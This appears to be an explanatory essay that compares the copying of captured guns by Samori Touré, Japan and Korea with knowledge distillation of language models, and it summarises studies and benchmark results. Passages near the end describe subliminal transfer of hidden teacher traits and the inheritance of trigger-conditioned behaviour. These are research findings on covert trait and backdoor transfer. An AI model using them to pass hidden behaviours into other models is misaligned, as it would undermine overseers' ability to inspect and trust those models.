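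This dependence did them less harm than one might expect. Silverman finds that over nearly three centuries, colonial and national governments could rarely cut off the supply. Native buyers cultivated several suppliers at once and paid well in furs, slaves and land, and some of the officials charged with stopping the trade took part in it. The Seminoles used several international sources to prolong a war with the United States in Florida and win concessions. According to the Newberry Library's notice for a talk by Silverman, the Blackfeet and Lakotas remained formidably armed until their subjugation.

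A people could fight effectively for generations with guns it could not make, as long as sellers competed for its business. That competition also gave buyers less reason to take on the hard work of making guns themselves. The trade also harmed less well-armed Native peoples. Silverman describes tribes that briefly controlled a new gun market and raided their neighbours for captives and hunting grounds, until those neighbours got guns of their own.

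### Samori Touré's rifles

Samori Touré, who ruled a large state in the West African interior and fought the French until 1898, had smiths who could copy modern rifles by hand. His soldiers first carried muskets from the coast, mostly from Freetown. Between mid-1891 and mid-1892 he replaced these with breech-loaders and repeating rifles bought directly from Freetown traders. By then, according to Legassick, he had also set up a firearms industry. Legassick's sources apparently disagree on which French rifle the smiths were making. Some name the Gras, a single-shot bolt-action rifle, and others the Kropatschek, a version of the Gras with a magazine under the barrel.

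Either would have been remarkable to make in a village forge, but the work was slow. Sea Lion Press, a popular-history site and not the strongest authority, puts the output at about twelve guns a week, or roughly 600 a year. At that rate the smiths would have needed more than thirty years to arm the 20,000 men of Samori's largest army, which he sent against the French in 1885. So he had to keep buying guns, and one French account gives the price of a repeater in captives.

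Ammunition was probably the greater difficulty. People in the region made powder for the old muskets from local saltpetre and charcoal, and imported only the sulphur. A breech-loader of the 1880s took a metal cartridge that held the bullet, the powder and a small explosive primer. The cartridge had to fit the chamber closely, and a smith could not make cartridges by the thousand as a factory could. Most of Samori's cartridges came from Spandau in Germany.

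When the French captured Samori's powder store at Tukoro, they found 70,000 cartridges, 80,000 loose cartridge cases, 300 kg of bullets and 50 tonnes of powder. If the figures are right, he was not short of powder. The loose cases suggest that his men were refilling used cases, or meant to. But the finished cartridges would have given 1,000 riflemen only seventy shots each, not much more than the musketeers had in the example above. Samori's forces also had German Mausers altered to take the French Gras cartridge, presumably so that one kind of ammunition would serve several kinds of rifle.

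The French advance then cut Samori off, at least partly, from Freetown. Legassick writes that the search for new supplies was a major preoccupation from 1893 to 1898, when Samori turned to routes through the Ivory Coast and the Gold Coast. His smiths had largely worked out how to make the rifle, but they could not make enough of them, and without imported cartridges even a perfect copy would soon have been useless.

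### Drill, formations and pay

Samori's men also learned from people how the French fought. One of his soldiers, Koruba Mussa, deserted to the French in 1891 and joined their cavalry. He later vanished from a battlefield while carrying a message, and the French assumed he was dead. In the 1892 campaign, a French cavalry charge halted when the riders heard him calling from the opposing line. Samori's army widely adopted French commands and techniques, and sometimes used French bugle calls to confuse the enemy. Étienne Péroz, a French officer who had once written that Samori's guns were useless beyond thirty paces, later came under accurate fire at 700 yards. Better rifles must account for much of that difference, but soldiers also have to learn to shoot accurately at that distance.

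Training mattered even more with muskets because each man was nearly helpless while reloading. A matchlock gunner could fire once or twice a minute. If a whole unit fires together once a minute, the enemy has a minute to charge between volleys. If the same men divide into three groups and take turns, there is a volley every twenty seconds. This rotation, known as volley fire, shortens the gaps between shots without increasing their total number. It works only if frightened men keep their places and reload in order. Even an expert could not learn the rotation or the discipline it requires by examining a musket.

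The Koreans understood that they had to copy more than the gun. Only about a fifth of the Japanese troops who invaded in 1592 carried muskets, according to Kang's thesis, and Yu Sŏngnyong credited the army's success partly to the way musketeers worked with swordsmen and pikemen. For their own drill, the Koreans learned from their Chinese allies the methods of Qi Jiguang, a general who had trained Chinese troops to fight pirates. They studied his manuals and watched his style of infantry in action. Musketeers did the most damage, archers covered them while they reloaded, and men with swords and spears kept the enemy off both. In a Korean manual based on Qi's methods, a cannon shot and a conch were the signal to get ready when the enemy came within a hundred paces, and a trumpet was the signal for the musketeers to fire, either all at once or in five successive volleys.

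Tactics may be the easiest to write down of all the knowledge a captured gun lacks, but putting them into practice was expensive. In 1593 Korea founded the Military Training Agency, a standing force that paid its soldiers a salary so they could train all year, while most Korean troops served in turns around the farming seasons. It grew from 500 men to 6,350 by 1658. Its share of the finance ministry's budget rose from a quarter in 1595 to as much as two-thirds by the late seventeenth century. The court introduced a special rice tax to help pay for it, and the army ran its own farms and a printing business.

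It is hard to say how quickly all this produced good soldiers. By 1594 some people at court already rated Korean musketeers above those of Japan and China, but the king was an enthusiast who gave horses to his best shots, so courtiers had reason to exaggerate. The Battle of Sarhu in 1619 is better evidence. Kang writes that heavy cavalry easily defeated poorly organised musketeers there, a quarter of a century after Korea had begun to train them. Korean musketeers did become famous as marksmen, and in 1654 and 1658 they helped to defeat Russian Cossacks on the Amur River. *A Comparative Analysis of the Recent Discussions on Late Joseon Military History* (Kim and Yun, 2025) reviews historians' debate about whether these changes amount to a "military revolution" like the one many see in Europe.

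Japanese commanders may have worked out volley fire for themselves. In the traditional story, the warlord Oda Nobunaga destroyed the Takeda clan's cavalry at Nagashino in 1575 with 3,000 gunners who fired in three rotating ranks. Many historians now doubt the rotation, because it comes from a later, embellished life of Nobunaga and is missing from the earlier chronicle by one of his retainers. The evidence from the 1590s is stronger but indirect. In 1593 the Chinese commander Song Yingchang worried that the Japanese would split into squads and shoot alternately, and King Sŏnjo soon feared that they would do so in three groups. Both men were describing what the enemy might do, so their remarks show that commanders in the region knew the idea but don't establish that anyone used it in a particular battle.

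The dispute over Nagashino therefore affects the date more than the broader point. The Dutch were also developing volley fire in the 1590s, and according to the UCLA essay, the Japanese and Dutch inventions came within twenty years of each other. Nothing suggests that the traders on Tanegashima taught the tactic. In Nanpo's account, they demonstrate how one man hits a small target. So the Japanese could probably reinvent a tactic that had not come with the gun. But even on the traditional date, this took them thirty-two years, with thousands of guns and almost constant civil war in which to experiment. A copier with a few captured muskets and no recent battles would have had much less experience to learn from.

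### Why some copiers succeeded anyway

For muskets, what a captured gun did not contain mostly delayed imitators rather than stopping them. Japan, China and Korea each began with a few foreign guns, and within a few generations each had found out or developed the rest and had its own gunmakers, powder and trained musketeers.

In the well-documented cases, however, the copiers learned from a visiting blacksmith, a defector from a gunmaking guild, or prisoners whom the king had ordered his men to spare. Korean artisans in the middle of the sixteenth century seem to have had only the guns, and their copies were liable to burst. Smiths elsewhere may have succeeded from a sample alone without anyone recording it, since chroniclers were more likely to notice a foreign teacher than months of trial and error.

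The successful copiers also had the right trades. MLIT notes that swordsmiths founded many of Japan's gunworks, and Kunitomo alone employed more than 1,000 craftspeople at its peak. Their rulers could pay for years of work and needed the guns for their wars. Kang describes the task as building "a system of knowledge, use, and production" around the gun, which is much more work than copying it. Native nations also fought wars and became expert with guns, but they lacked the metal trades. Samori had smiths, money and men who knew French drill, but within a few years the French drove him from his main source of supply.

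Guns had also changed by Samori's time. His smiths may well have been as capable as those who armed Japan. But a sixteenth-century army could supply its muskets with lead, charcoal, sulphur and saltpetre, which villagers extracted from silkworm droppings and urine. A repeating rifle needed factory-made cartridges. Aircraft and other complex weapons would later depend on far more factories.

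## How a student model learns from another model's answers

A student model is normally a working language model before it is trained on any of the teacher's answers, much as the Tanegashima blacksmiths could already forge iron. Distillation adjusts the student's existing weights.

### From prompts to training data

The developer first chooses prompts, such as mathematics problems, programming tasks or ordinary requests from users. Choosing them cleverly may not help much. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, Hasan (2026) tried picking prompts on which the student and teacher disagreed, and found this no more reliable than drawing prompts at random from each category.

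The developer then sends the prompts to the teacher, saves the answers and discards the bad ones. *Imprinting* (2026), a study of what else a student picks up along with the skill, used 16,364 science and technology questions. Each teacher answered with step-by-step working, four times per question for one set of questions and once for the other. The researchers checked the answers against official ones or had another model judge them, and kept the first correct answer to each question. A filter like this removes wrong answers but keeps right answers reached through faulty working.

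Finally, the student trains on what is left. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If x is the prompt, y is the teacher's answer and q is the probability that the student assigns, training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log q(y | x) = −log q(y₁ | x) − log q(y₂ | x, y₁) − log q(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

Suppose the teacher's answer has three tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30 = 3.21. Most of the loss comes from the third token, to which the student gave a low probability, so training changes the student's prediction for that token most. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of training as the standard method when the teacher can be accessed only through a paid interface.

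### What samples reveal and what probabilities reveal

The original method used more information than the text. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, worked mainly with classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of categories. Their student learned to match the probability pᵢ that the teacher gave to every category i:

loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

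The probabilities a teacher model gives to wrong categories are also informative. Given a picture of a BMW, a classifier may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times larger than the one it gives "carrot". A student that matches both probabilities learns something about which things look alike.

Suppose a teacher model can give three answers to a prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A developer who can see these probabilities gets all three exactly from a single query, while one who sees only the answers has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. If the second developer collects just one answer, training will push the student towards always giving that answer, and there is a 30% chance that it is B or C. Ten samples will contain seven As, two Bs and one C on average, but there is a 35% chance that they include no C. With 100 samples, the estimate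 for A is typically off by four or five percentage points, and it takes 10,000 to bring that below half a point.

Over many samples, the average text-only loss approaches −(0.7 log q(A) + 0.2 log q(B) + 0.1 log q(C)), the loss that Hinton and colleagues used, so the outsider is aiming at the same result but needs more queries to reach it. Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, calculated how many more for a simplified student that learns each question separately. In the table, S is the number of possible questions, A the number of possible answers and n the number of samples.

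| What the teacher returns | How the student's error shrinks | Extra samples for a tenfold cut in error |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | √(SA/n) | 100 times as many |
| An answer and its probability | SA/n | 10 times as many |
| The probabilities of all answers | S/n | 10 times as many |

These are worst cases. Zhao and Zhu also show that a student can do much better with samples alone when the teacher nearly always gives the same answer to a question, as it might for a simple sum. A real student also applies what it learns from one question to similar ones, which the simplified student cannot do.

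When a teacher is almost certain, the small probabilities barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by raising the "temperature", T, in the formula that turns a model's raw scores z into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature, T, is normally 1. At T = 2, the teacher's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so the unlikely answers count for more while the student is learning.

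"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on handwritten digits. A small network, the student, made 146 errors on the test images when it trained alone and 74 when it also learned to match the probabilities of a large network, the teacher, which made 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely. They chose the size of that correction using the test results, so the figure is somewhat inflated. Even so, the student could only have learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave "3" on images of other digits, since the teacher's top answer for those images would hardly ever have been 3.

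Language models show a milder version of the same loss of information. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) trained small students on one answer per prompt from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that the students' answers varied less than the teacher's. Students trained on five answers per prompt reproduced the teacher's pattern of variation better and came closer to the correct answers. The narrowing may not be inevitable, since in another of their tests the students' answers varied about as much as the teacher's.

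### Learning from the student's own attempts

A student trained only on the teacher's text also has a problem called exposure bias. During training, it predicts each token from text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. If it had a 1% chance at each token of departing from what the teacher would have written, it would have a 37% chance of writing 100 tokens without a departure, and less than a 1% chance of writing 500. Many departures are harmless changes of wording. But after a real mistake, the student is in a situation its training examples seldom covered, so it is more likely to make another.

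*On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares learning from another model's answers to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose strong moves come in positions that a novice rarely reaches. To address this, the company has the student write its own answer and the teacher grade every token. The grade is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's. In one example, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave low grades to the tokens where the reasoning went wrong, but not to the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text.

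This method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and an outsider usually cannot get them. Two newer methods work with text alone.

In generative adversarial distillation, another model takes the place of the missing probabilities. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, collected answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts. They then trained a model called a discriminator, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, D. Its training reduces:

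−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, which means the discriminator cannot distinguish the two answers, and a teacher score 2 points above the student's gives 0.88. The student uses its own score as the reward in reinforcement learning, so it learns to write answers that the discriminator classifies as the teacher's.

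The discriminator has to keep learning alongside the student. When the researchers froze it, the student began producing very long answers that no longer resembled the teacher's after only about 300 training steps. Chen and colleagues say that training two models against each other is also slow and unstable, and they propose a simpler method. They record the student's answers once, before any training, and then train the student to prefer the teacher's answers to the recorded ones. They report similar quality in a tenth of the time. The method assumes that the teacher's answer is nearly always better, which is reasonable for the small students they used but less so for a student that is already close to its teacher in ability.

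Rubric-based distillation gives the student more specific feedback. In the method of Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, a model reads four of the teacher's answers to a prompt alongside eight attempts by the student, and writes a list of weighted criteria that separate good answers from the student's current ones. A checker then marks each attempt without knowing where it came from, and the reward is:

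reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

One problem was to determine whether any whole number n makes n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 divisible by 2024. The first three terms equal n(n + 1)(n + 2), which is always even, so adding 1 gives an odd number, which 2024 cannot divide. The rubric had five criteria with a total weight of 22. An attempt that factorised correctly but never proved the general point about odd and even numbers scored 17/22, or 0.77. An attempt with a made-up derivation and a guessed answer scored 5/22, or 0.23. When a judge gave each attempt a single overall mark instead, the scores were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.55.

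Hong and colleagues also tested whether the rewards identified correct work. In randomly chosen pairs of attempts at competition mathematics, one right and one wrong, the rubric scored the right one higher about 90% of the time. The teacher's own probabilities were higher for the right one only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance, probably because a model gives high probability to fluent text in its own style whether or not the reasoning is sound. The comparison is a little unfair to the full-access method, which trains on the difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities rather than on the teacher's alone. Still, the rubric students also did better after training, so lacking the teacher's probabilities may be less of a handicap for an outsider than the sampling theory suggests. However, the rubric method has to keep querying the teacher during training, because the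 teacher both writes the criteria and marks the attempts.

### What a reasoning trace adds

Many methods can lead to the same answer, so a final answer does not show which one the teacher used. Suppose a teacher is asked whether 8.9 or 8.10 is larger and answers 8.9. A student that sees only this answer might learn to pick the shorter number. A trace in which the teacher compares the first digits after the decimal point, 9 and 1, rules out that method.

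*CoT Information* (2025) expresses this mathematically. CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace. When a student sees only final answers, the number of examples it needs grows roughly as d/ε, where d measures how many methods it has to choose among and ε is the error rate allowed. When it also sees the working, the number grows as d/I, where I measures how easily a wrong method can be detected from the working and answer together. If two methods give different answers to 1% of questions but show different working on half of them, a student would need about 100 final answers to tell them apart, but only about two traces.

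Traces also suit language models because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token. It may be unable to answer a hard question directly but able to do each of the small steps that lead to the answer. Training on a 1,000-token trace teaches the student those steps one at a time, whereas a final answer may be a single number. Some traces also include corrections of the teacher's own mistakes, which give the student a few examples of how to recover from an error.

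The smiths on Tanegashima had a finished gun but still needed someone to show them how to close the breech. A reasoning trace is more like that lesson than like the gun, which is one reason developers hide traces. However, the written steps may leave out much of the computation that produced them. More reasoning also doesn't always help a student model. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) notes that accuracy can fall when a model reasons for more steps than its training examples contained, partly because it builds on its earlier mistakes with growing confidence.

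### Matching the score and matching the behaviour

A student can succeed as often as its teacher without behaving like it. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, separate a student's accuracy on new examples from its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the teacher's predictions. A simple measure of fidelity is agreement:

agreement = (number of test questions on which student and teacher give the same answer) / (number of test questions)

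Two models can agree often even if neither learned from the other. Suppose three separately trained models are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of questions. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of questions, but the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%, because both are usually right. Stanton and colleagues therefore also train a student on a different teacher, and check whether it agrees with the original teacher less than that teacher's own student does.

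In one study, fidelity was surprisingly hard to achieve. An image classifier failed to match a teacher of identical design, so a lack of capacity could not be the reason, and extra training images did not close the gap. Some students were more accurate than their teachers, which is possible only if the copy is imperfect. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found a similar pattern in language models with up to 7 billion weights. Distillation made most of them more accurate, but the students that reasoned most like the teacher did not reliably perform better. The study measured similarity of reasoning by overlap in wording, but a second measure, designed to compare meaning, agreed closely with the first and led to the same conclusions.

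Hasan measured the remaining difference between student and teacher by having a judge model guess which of two answers came from the teacher. For one pair of Qwen models, the judge was right about 66% of the time before distillation and 58% afterwards. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The remaining differences were clearest in formatting, on technical questions and on slightly altered prompts.

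Copying behaviour includes copying mistakes, much as the Japanese smiths copied the snap lock along with the rest of the gun. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built teachers that ended a list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs, an error the students hardly ever made at first. Students trained on the teachers' text came to make it about as often as the teachers. When the students instead wrote their own answers and the teacher graded each token, the error barely appeared within the normal training run, because the students rarely made it and so the teacher rarely had a chance to grade it well. This method delayed the error but did not reliably prevent it, since some students picked it up in longer runs, and students that already made it about once in a thousand answers adopted it quickly.

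Li and colleagues did not filter out the faulty lists before training on the text. Checking the length of every list would have caught this error, but a filter catches only the errors its developer thought to check for.

### Traits that the answers do not show

A student model can pick up some of its teacher's traits from data that appears unrelated to them, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. A teacher model that favoured a particular animal, such as the owl, wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that referred to the animal and trained a student on the numbers. The student then named that animal more often than before when asked for its favourite.

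Cloud and colleagues explained this by the fact that both models had started from the same weights. A simplified version of their argument needs little mathematics. Suppose the teacher's training changed its weights by a small amount, Δ. Its outputs then shift by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. If a student with the original weights takes a small step towards matching those outputs, its own weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the two changes is:

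Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

It is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts were about. Because the same weights affect the student's answers about both numbers and animals, moving the student towards the teacher on one can also move it towards the teacher on the other.

Tang and colleagues found that shared starting weights make a great difference but are not strictly necessary, whereas *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats them as a requirement. Tang and colleagues tested small models of 160 million weights and counted the runs in which the student came to favour the animal more than any comparison student did. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same base model, and the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points in those runs. It happened in 19% of runs when the starting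 weights and the order of training data were different, with a typical rise of less than one point.

The signal can be as simple as how often the teacher writes each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that used each number as often as the teacher had. These kept 40–92% of the effect in one family of models, but only 5–36% in another. A reader checking the sequences one by one for mentions of animals would have found nothing.

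Subliminal learning is a real concern for a company that distils its own models, since teacher and student often share a base model. An outsider who trains a Qwen model on GPT-5's answers should see much less of it. However, ordinary prose can carry more information than numbers, and Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text. Behaviour tied to a hidden trigger seems to transfer less readily. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), teachers refused almost every request that contained a secret trigger, but students trained only on text inherited little of this behaviour. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities could inherit much more.

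### Measuring a gun and sampling a model

A smith could learn what size of ball a captured gun took by measuring its bore once, but a developer who distils a model has only the teacher's answers to certain prompts. Hasan therefore treats any claim that two models behave alike as relative to the prompts tested and to the judge trying to tell them apart. The student may do well far beyond its training prompts, as the digit classifier did with 3s, but the developer has to test it to find out.

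A student model can have far fewer weights than its teacher and arrange them differently. Hinton and colleagues thought people had been slow to try distillation because they equated a model's knowledge with its weights. Hinton's group preferred to think of that knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a model of a different design can also learn. Chi and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 14 billion weights on GPT-5-Chat's answers without needing to know how OpenAI had built it. A copied gun was more constrained, because its barrel had to be about as strong as the original's to hold the same charge.

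## How much capability reaches the student in experiments

A smith could test a copied gun by loading it and firing it. A developer has to give a student model hundreds of questions, and the result depends a good deal on which questions they are. Researchers often test the student before and after training and give the teacher the same questions. Anyone can then work out how much of the gap between the two models the training closed:

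share of gap closed = (trained student − untrained student) / (teacher − untrained student)

If a student goes from 20% to 50% and its teacher scores 80%, training has closed half the gap.

### Students that sounded like ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Vicuna's developers put their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by training GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

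Tests with known answers gave a very different result. On factual questions, programming and general problem-solving, students trained on these conversations did no better than the untrained models, and sometimes did worse. They had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before training and 81% of the time after, almost as often as ChatGPT did when it answered the same question again. One student's explanation of a technical method had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary, but its content was wrong throughout. The crowd workers were not experts and could easily miss such errors. The Korean muskets cast in bronze had a similar fault, because they looked right but were liable to burst.

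The choice of training data explains part of this failure. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA scored 20 before imitation training and 15 after training on the broad mix of conversations. When the researchers instead trained it on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, it scored 27. ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrower training closed almost two-thirds of the gap. Using a larger base model helped more than adding conversations. Gudibande and colleagues advised open-source developers to work on better base models instead of imitation.

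### What reasoning traces changed

Most of those conversations showed the student an answer but little of the reasoning behind it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model which writes out a long reasoning trace that users can read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used R1 to produce 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned open-weight Qwen and Llama models on them. The company did not use reinforcement learning on these students.

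The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, scoring each attempt separately. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong school students, and MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
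|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 32-billion base model, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

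The largest Qwen student came within 10 points of R1 on every test. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion of them for each token, so this student needs far less storage but not much less computation to run. The smallest student did much better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model of 2024, in mathematics but much worse in science and programming. It scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

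Large and small students differ partly in reliability. When each student made 64 attempts at every problem and gave its most common answer, the students with 7 and 32 billion weights both solved 25 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. Their teacher, R1, solved 26 by majority vote. So the smaller student could find the right answer to nearly as many problems as R1, but it was much more likely to be wrong on any one attempt.

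DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning by training two copies of the same 32-billion-parameter base model, one by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and the other on R1's answers. The distilled copy scored 26 points higher on AIME and 17 higher on LiveCodeBench. On MATH-500 the difference was under three points, because both copies were near the maximum score.

Reinforcement learning worked even less well on smaller models. In DeepSeek's early trials, general models of 7 and 16 billion weights did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and their longer answers became repetitive. A 7-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3%, but a student of the same size taught by R1 scored 55.5%. Small models seldom produce long correct solutions for reinforcement learning to reward, and R1's traces supply thousands of them.

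This comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, which is reasonable for judging what an imitator can gain, since the imitator doesn't pay for that training. But the comparison doesn't show that developers can do without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concluded that further advances may need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

### A small student taught by GPT-5.2

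A developer who wants to copy a closed model usually can't read its full reasoning traces. Hong and colleagues tested how much a student could learn without them. They used rubric-based distillation to train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, with the chat version of GPT-5.2 as the teacher. The student trained separately on about 17,000 mathematics problems, 20,000 science questions and 20,000 medical questions.

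Qwen3-4B can answer directly or write a long reasoning trace first. The "untrained", "trained" and last columns of this table all refer to this model. The trained student answered directly. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, HealthBench tests medical answers, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

| Test | Untrained | Trained | Teacher | Untrained, with reasoning trace |
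|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 24.2 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 70.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.8 | 58.8 | 67.1 | 59.6 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 10.4 | 31.7 | 43.8 | 33.3 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 7.1 | 41.7 | 57.5 | 48.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 35.7 | 36.5 | 78.7 | 53.6 |
| HealthBench | 83.3 | 84.9 | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| IFEval | 85.2 | 85.3 | 94.4 | 86.5 |

The student gained 21 to 41 points in mathematics, closing 64–82% of the gap, but less than a point in science, closing 2%. The teacher's answers, criteria and marking cost an estimated $1,500 in fees.

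The training method made a large difference. In another test, Hong and colleagues used an open-weight Qwen teacher that averaged 56.5% on the four mathematics competitions. Plain imitation of its answers raised the student's average only from 15.6% to 17.3%, whereas the rubric method raised it to 45.9%. R1's students also learned by plain imitation, but from nearly fifty times as many examples, with long traces. A poor result from imitation may therefore be due more to the training data than to limits on what the student can learn.

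### Web agents and long tasks

Many AI models now work as agents, which take dozens of actions in a row and must deal with the results of their own mistakes. *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to train small models to operate a web browser. The students first imitated GPT-5.5's successful runs. GPT-5.5 then read the students' failed runs, found the first mistake in each, and rewrote everything from that point in the student's style.

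On a set of practice websites, training raised the share of tasks completed by a Qwen model with 4 billion weights from 1% to 41%, and by a small Gemma model from Google from 3% to 40%. GPT-5.5 completed 71%. The students still completed 32–39% on five other designs of the same sites, which they had not trained on, so they had learned something more general than where to click on particular pages. But on live websites, the Qwen students stayed below 8% with every training method.

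The larger student, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored below the 4-billion one on all six designs, with 35% against 41% on the design both had trained on. Chance could explain some of this small gap, but the result does show that a bigger student doesn't always copy more.

In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student ask its teacher, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for advice in ordinary language while it worked on long tasks. The student then learned from its own successful runs to do the same tasks alone. This is closer to Yaita's lessons with the foreign smith than to studying a gun, because the student can ask about the step it is having trouble with.

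Working without help, the student raised its average score across five kinds of work from 45.3 to 59.8 after training. The teacher averaged 80.7, so training closed 41% of the gap. The student closed 85% of the gap in visual design, where the teacher scored only 50.4, but less than a fifth in coding. It also improved by about five points on each of two outside tests of command-line work and software repair. When the researchers deleted the teacher's replies from the training material and kept everything else, the average fell by 2.9 points, so the teacher's advice contributed to the gain.

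A student of the same size that learned by reinforcement learning alone reached 54.2, so well over half the improvement was available without distillation. Luo and colleagues also tried five other ways of distilling from text, and none beat reinforcement learning. The rubric method, which had added up to 41 points in mathematics, added about four here. The researchers were promoting their own method and may have tuned it more carefully than the others. Even so, the results differ sharply from DeepSeek's, perhaps because the tasks differ. A worked solution contains most of what a student needs for a mathematics problem, but in a long task the student keeps reaching situations that the teacher's runs never covered.

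### Similar answers and similar ability

Hasan trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights and a Llama model with one billion on 4,000 answers from models of the same families with three billion weights, then measured how closely the students' answers resembled their teachers' rather than their ability. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, similarity rose from 0.79 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.81 to 0.87 for Llama.

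Hasan also trained small classifiers to tell a student's answers from its teacher's. One was right about 78% of the time for the Qwen pair before distillation and 60% afterwards. For Llama, one classifier fell to 50%, no better than guessing, but another was still right 55% of the time. So one classifier may still be able to tell the answers apart when another can't.

None of these figures measures whether the answers are correct. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, by Ye, Dong and colleagues, students that simply imitated GPT-5-Chat shared more short phrases with it than students trained with a discriminator, but scored lower for quality. On a set of prompts from a different source, all three Qwen students were slightly worse after imitation than before it.

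Conversely, a student can perform well but reason unlike its teacher. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) takes the first half of its title from a Chinese story about a man who tried to copy the walk of the people of Handan and forgot how to walk. The study measured the correlation between how much models reason about a problem and how long people spend on it. The correlation was 0.53 for the base models and lower after distillation from R1, and the structure of the students' reasoning was little like R1's. The AIME scores of R1's students show that such a model can still reach the right answer.

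### Why the gains are uneven

The results may be uneven because distillation draws out skills a base model nearly has more readily than it adds knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues held a similar view, regarding pre-training as the main source of a model's abilities and later training as a light adjustment that helps the model use what it already knows. They also warned that if the teacher states facts the student has never learned, imitating it may teach the student to state things confidently without knowing them.

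The last column of Hong and colleagues' results supports this explanation for mathematics. On all four competitions, the untrained student with a reasoning trace scored higher than the trained student without one. Most of the skill was therefore already in the weights, and training taught the model to use it when answering directly. When Hong and colleagues trained the student with reasoning traces on, it gained only 5–9 points in mathematics, because less unused skill remained.

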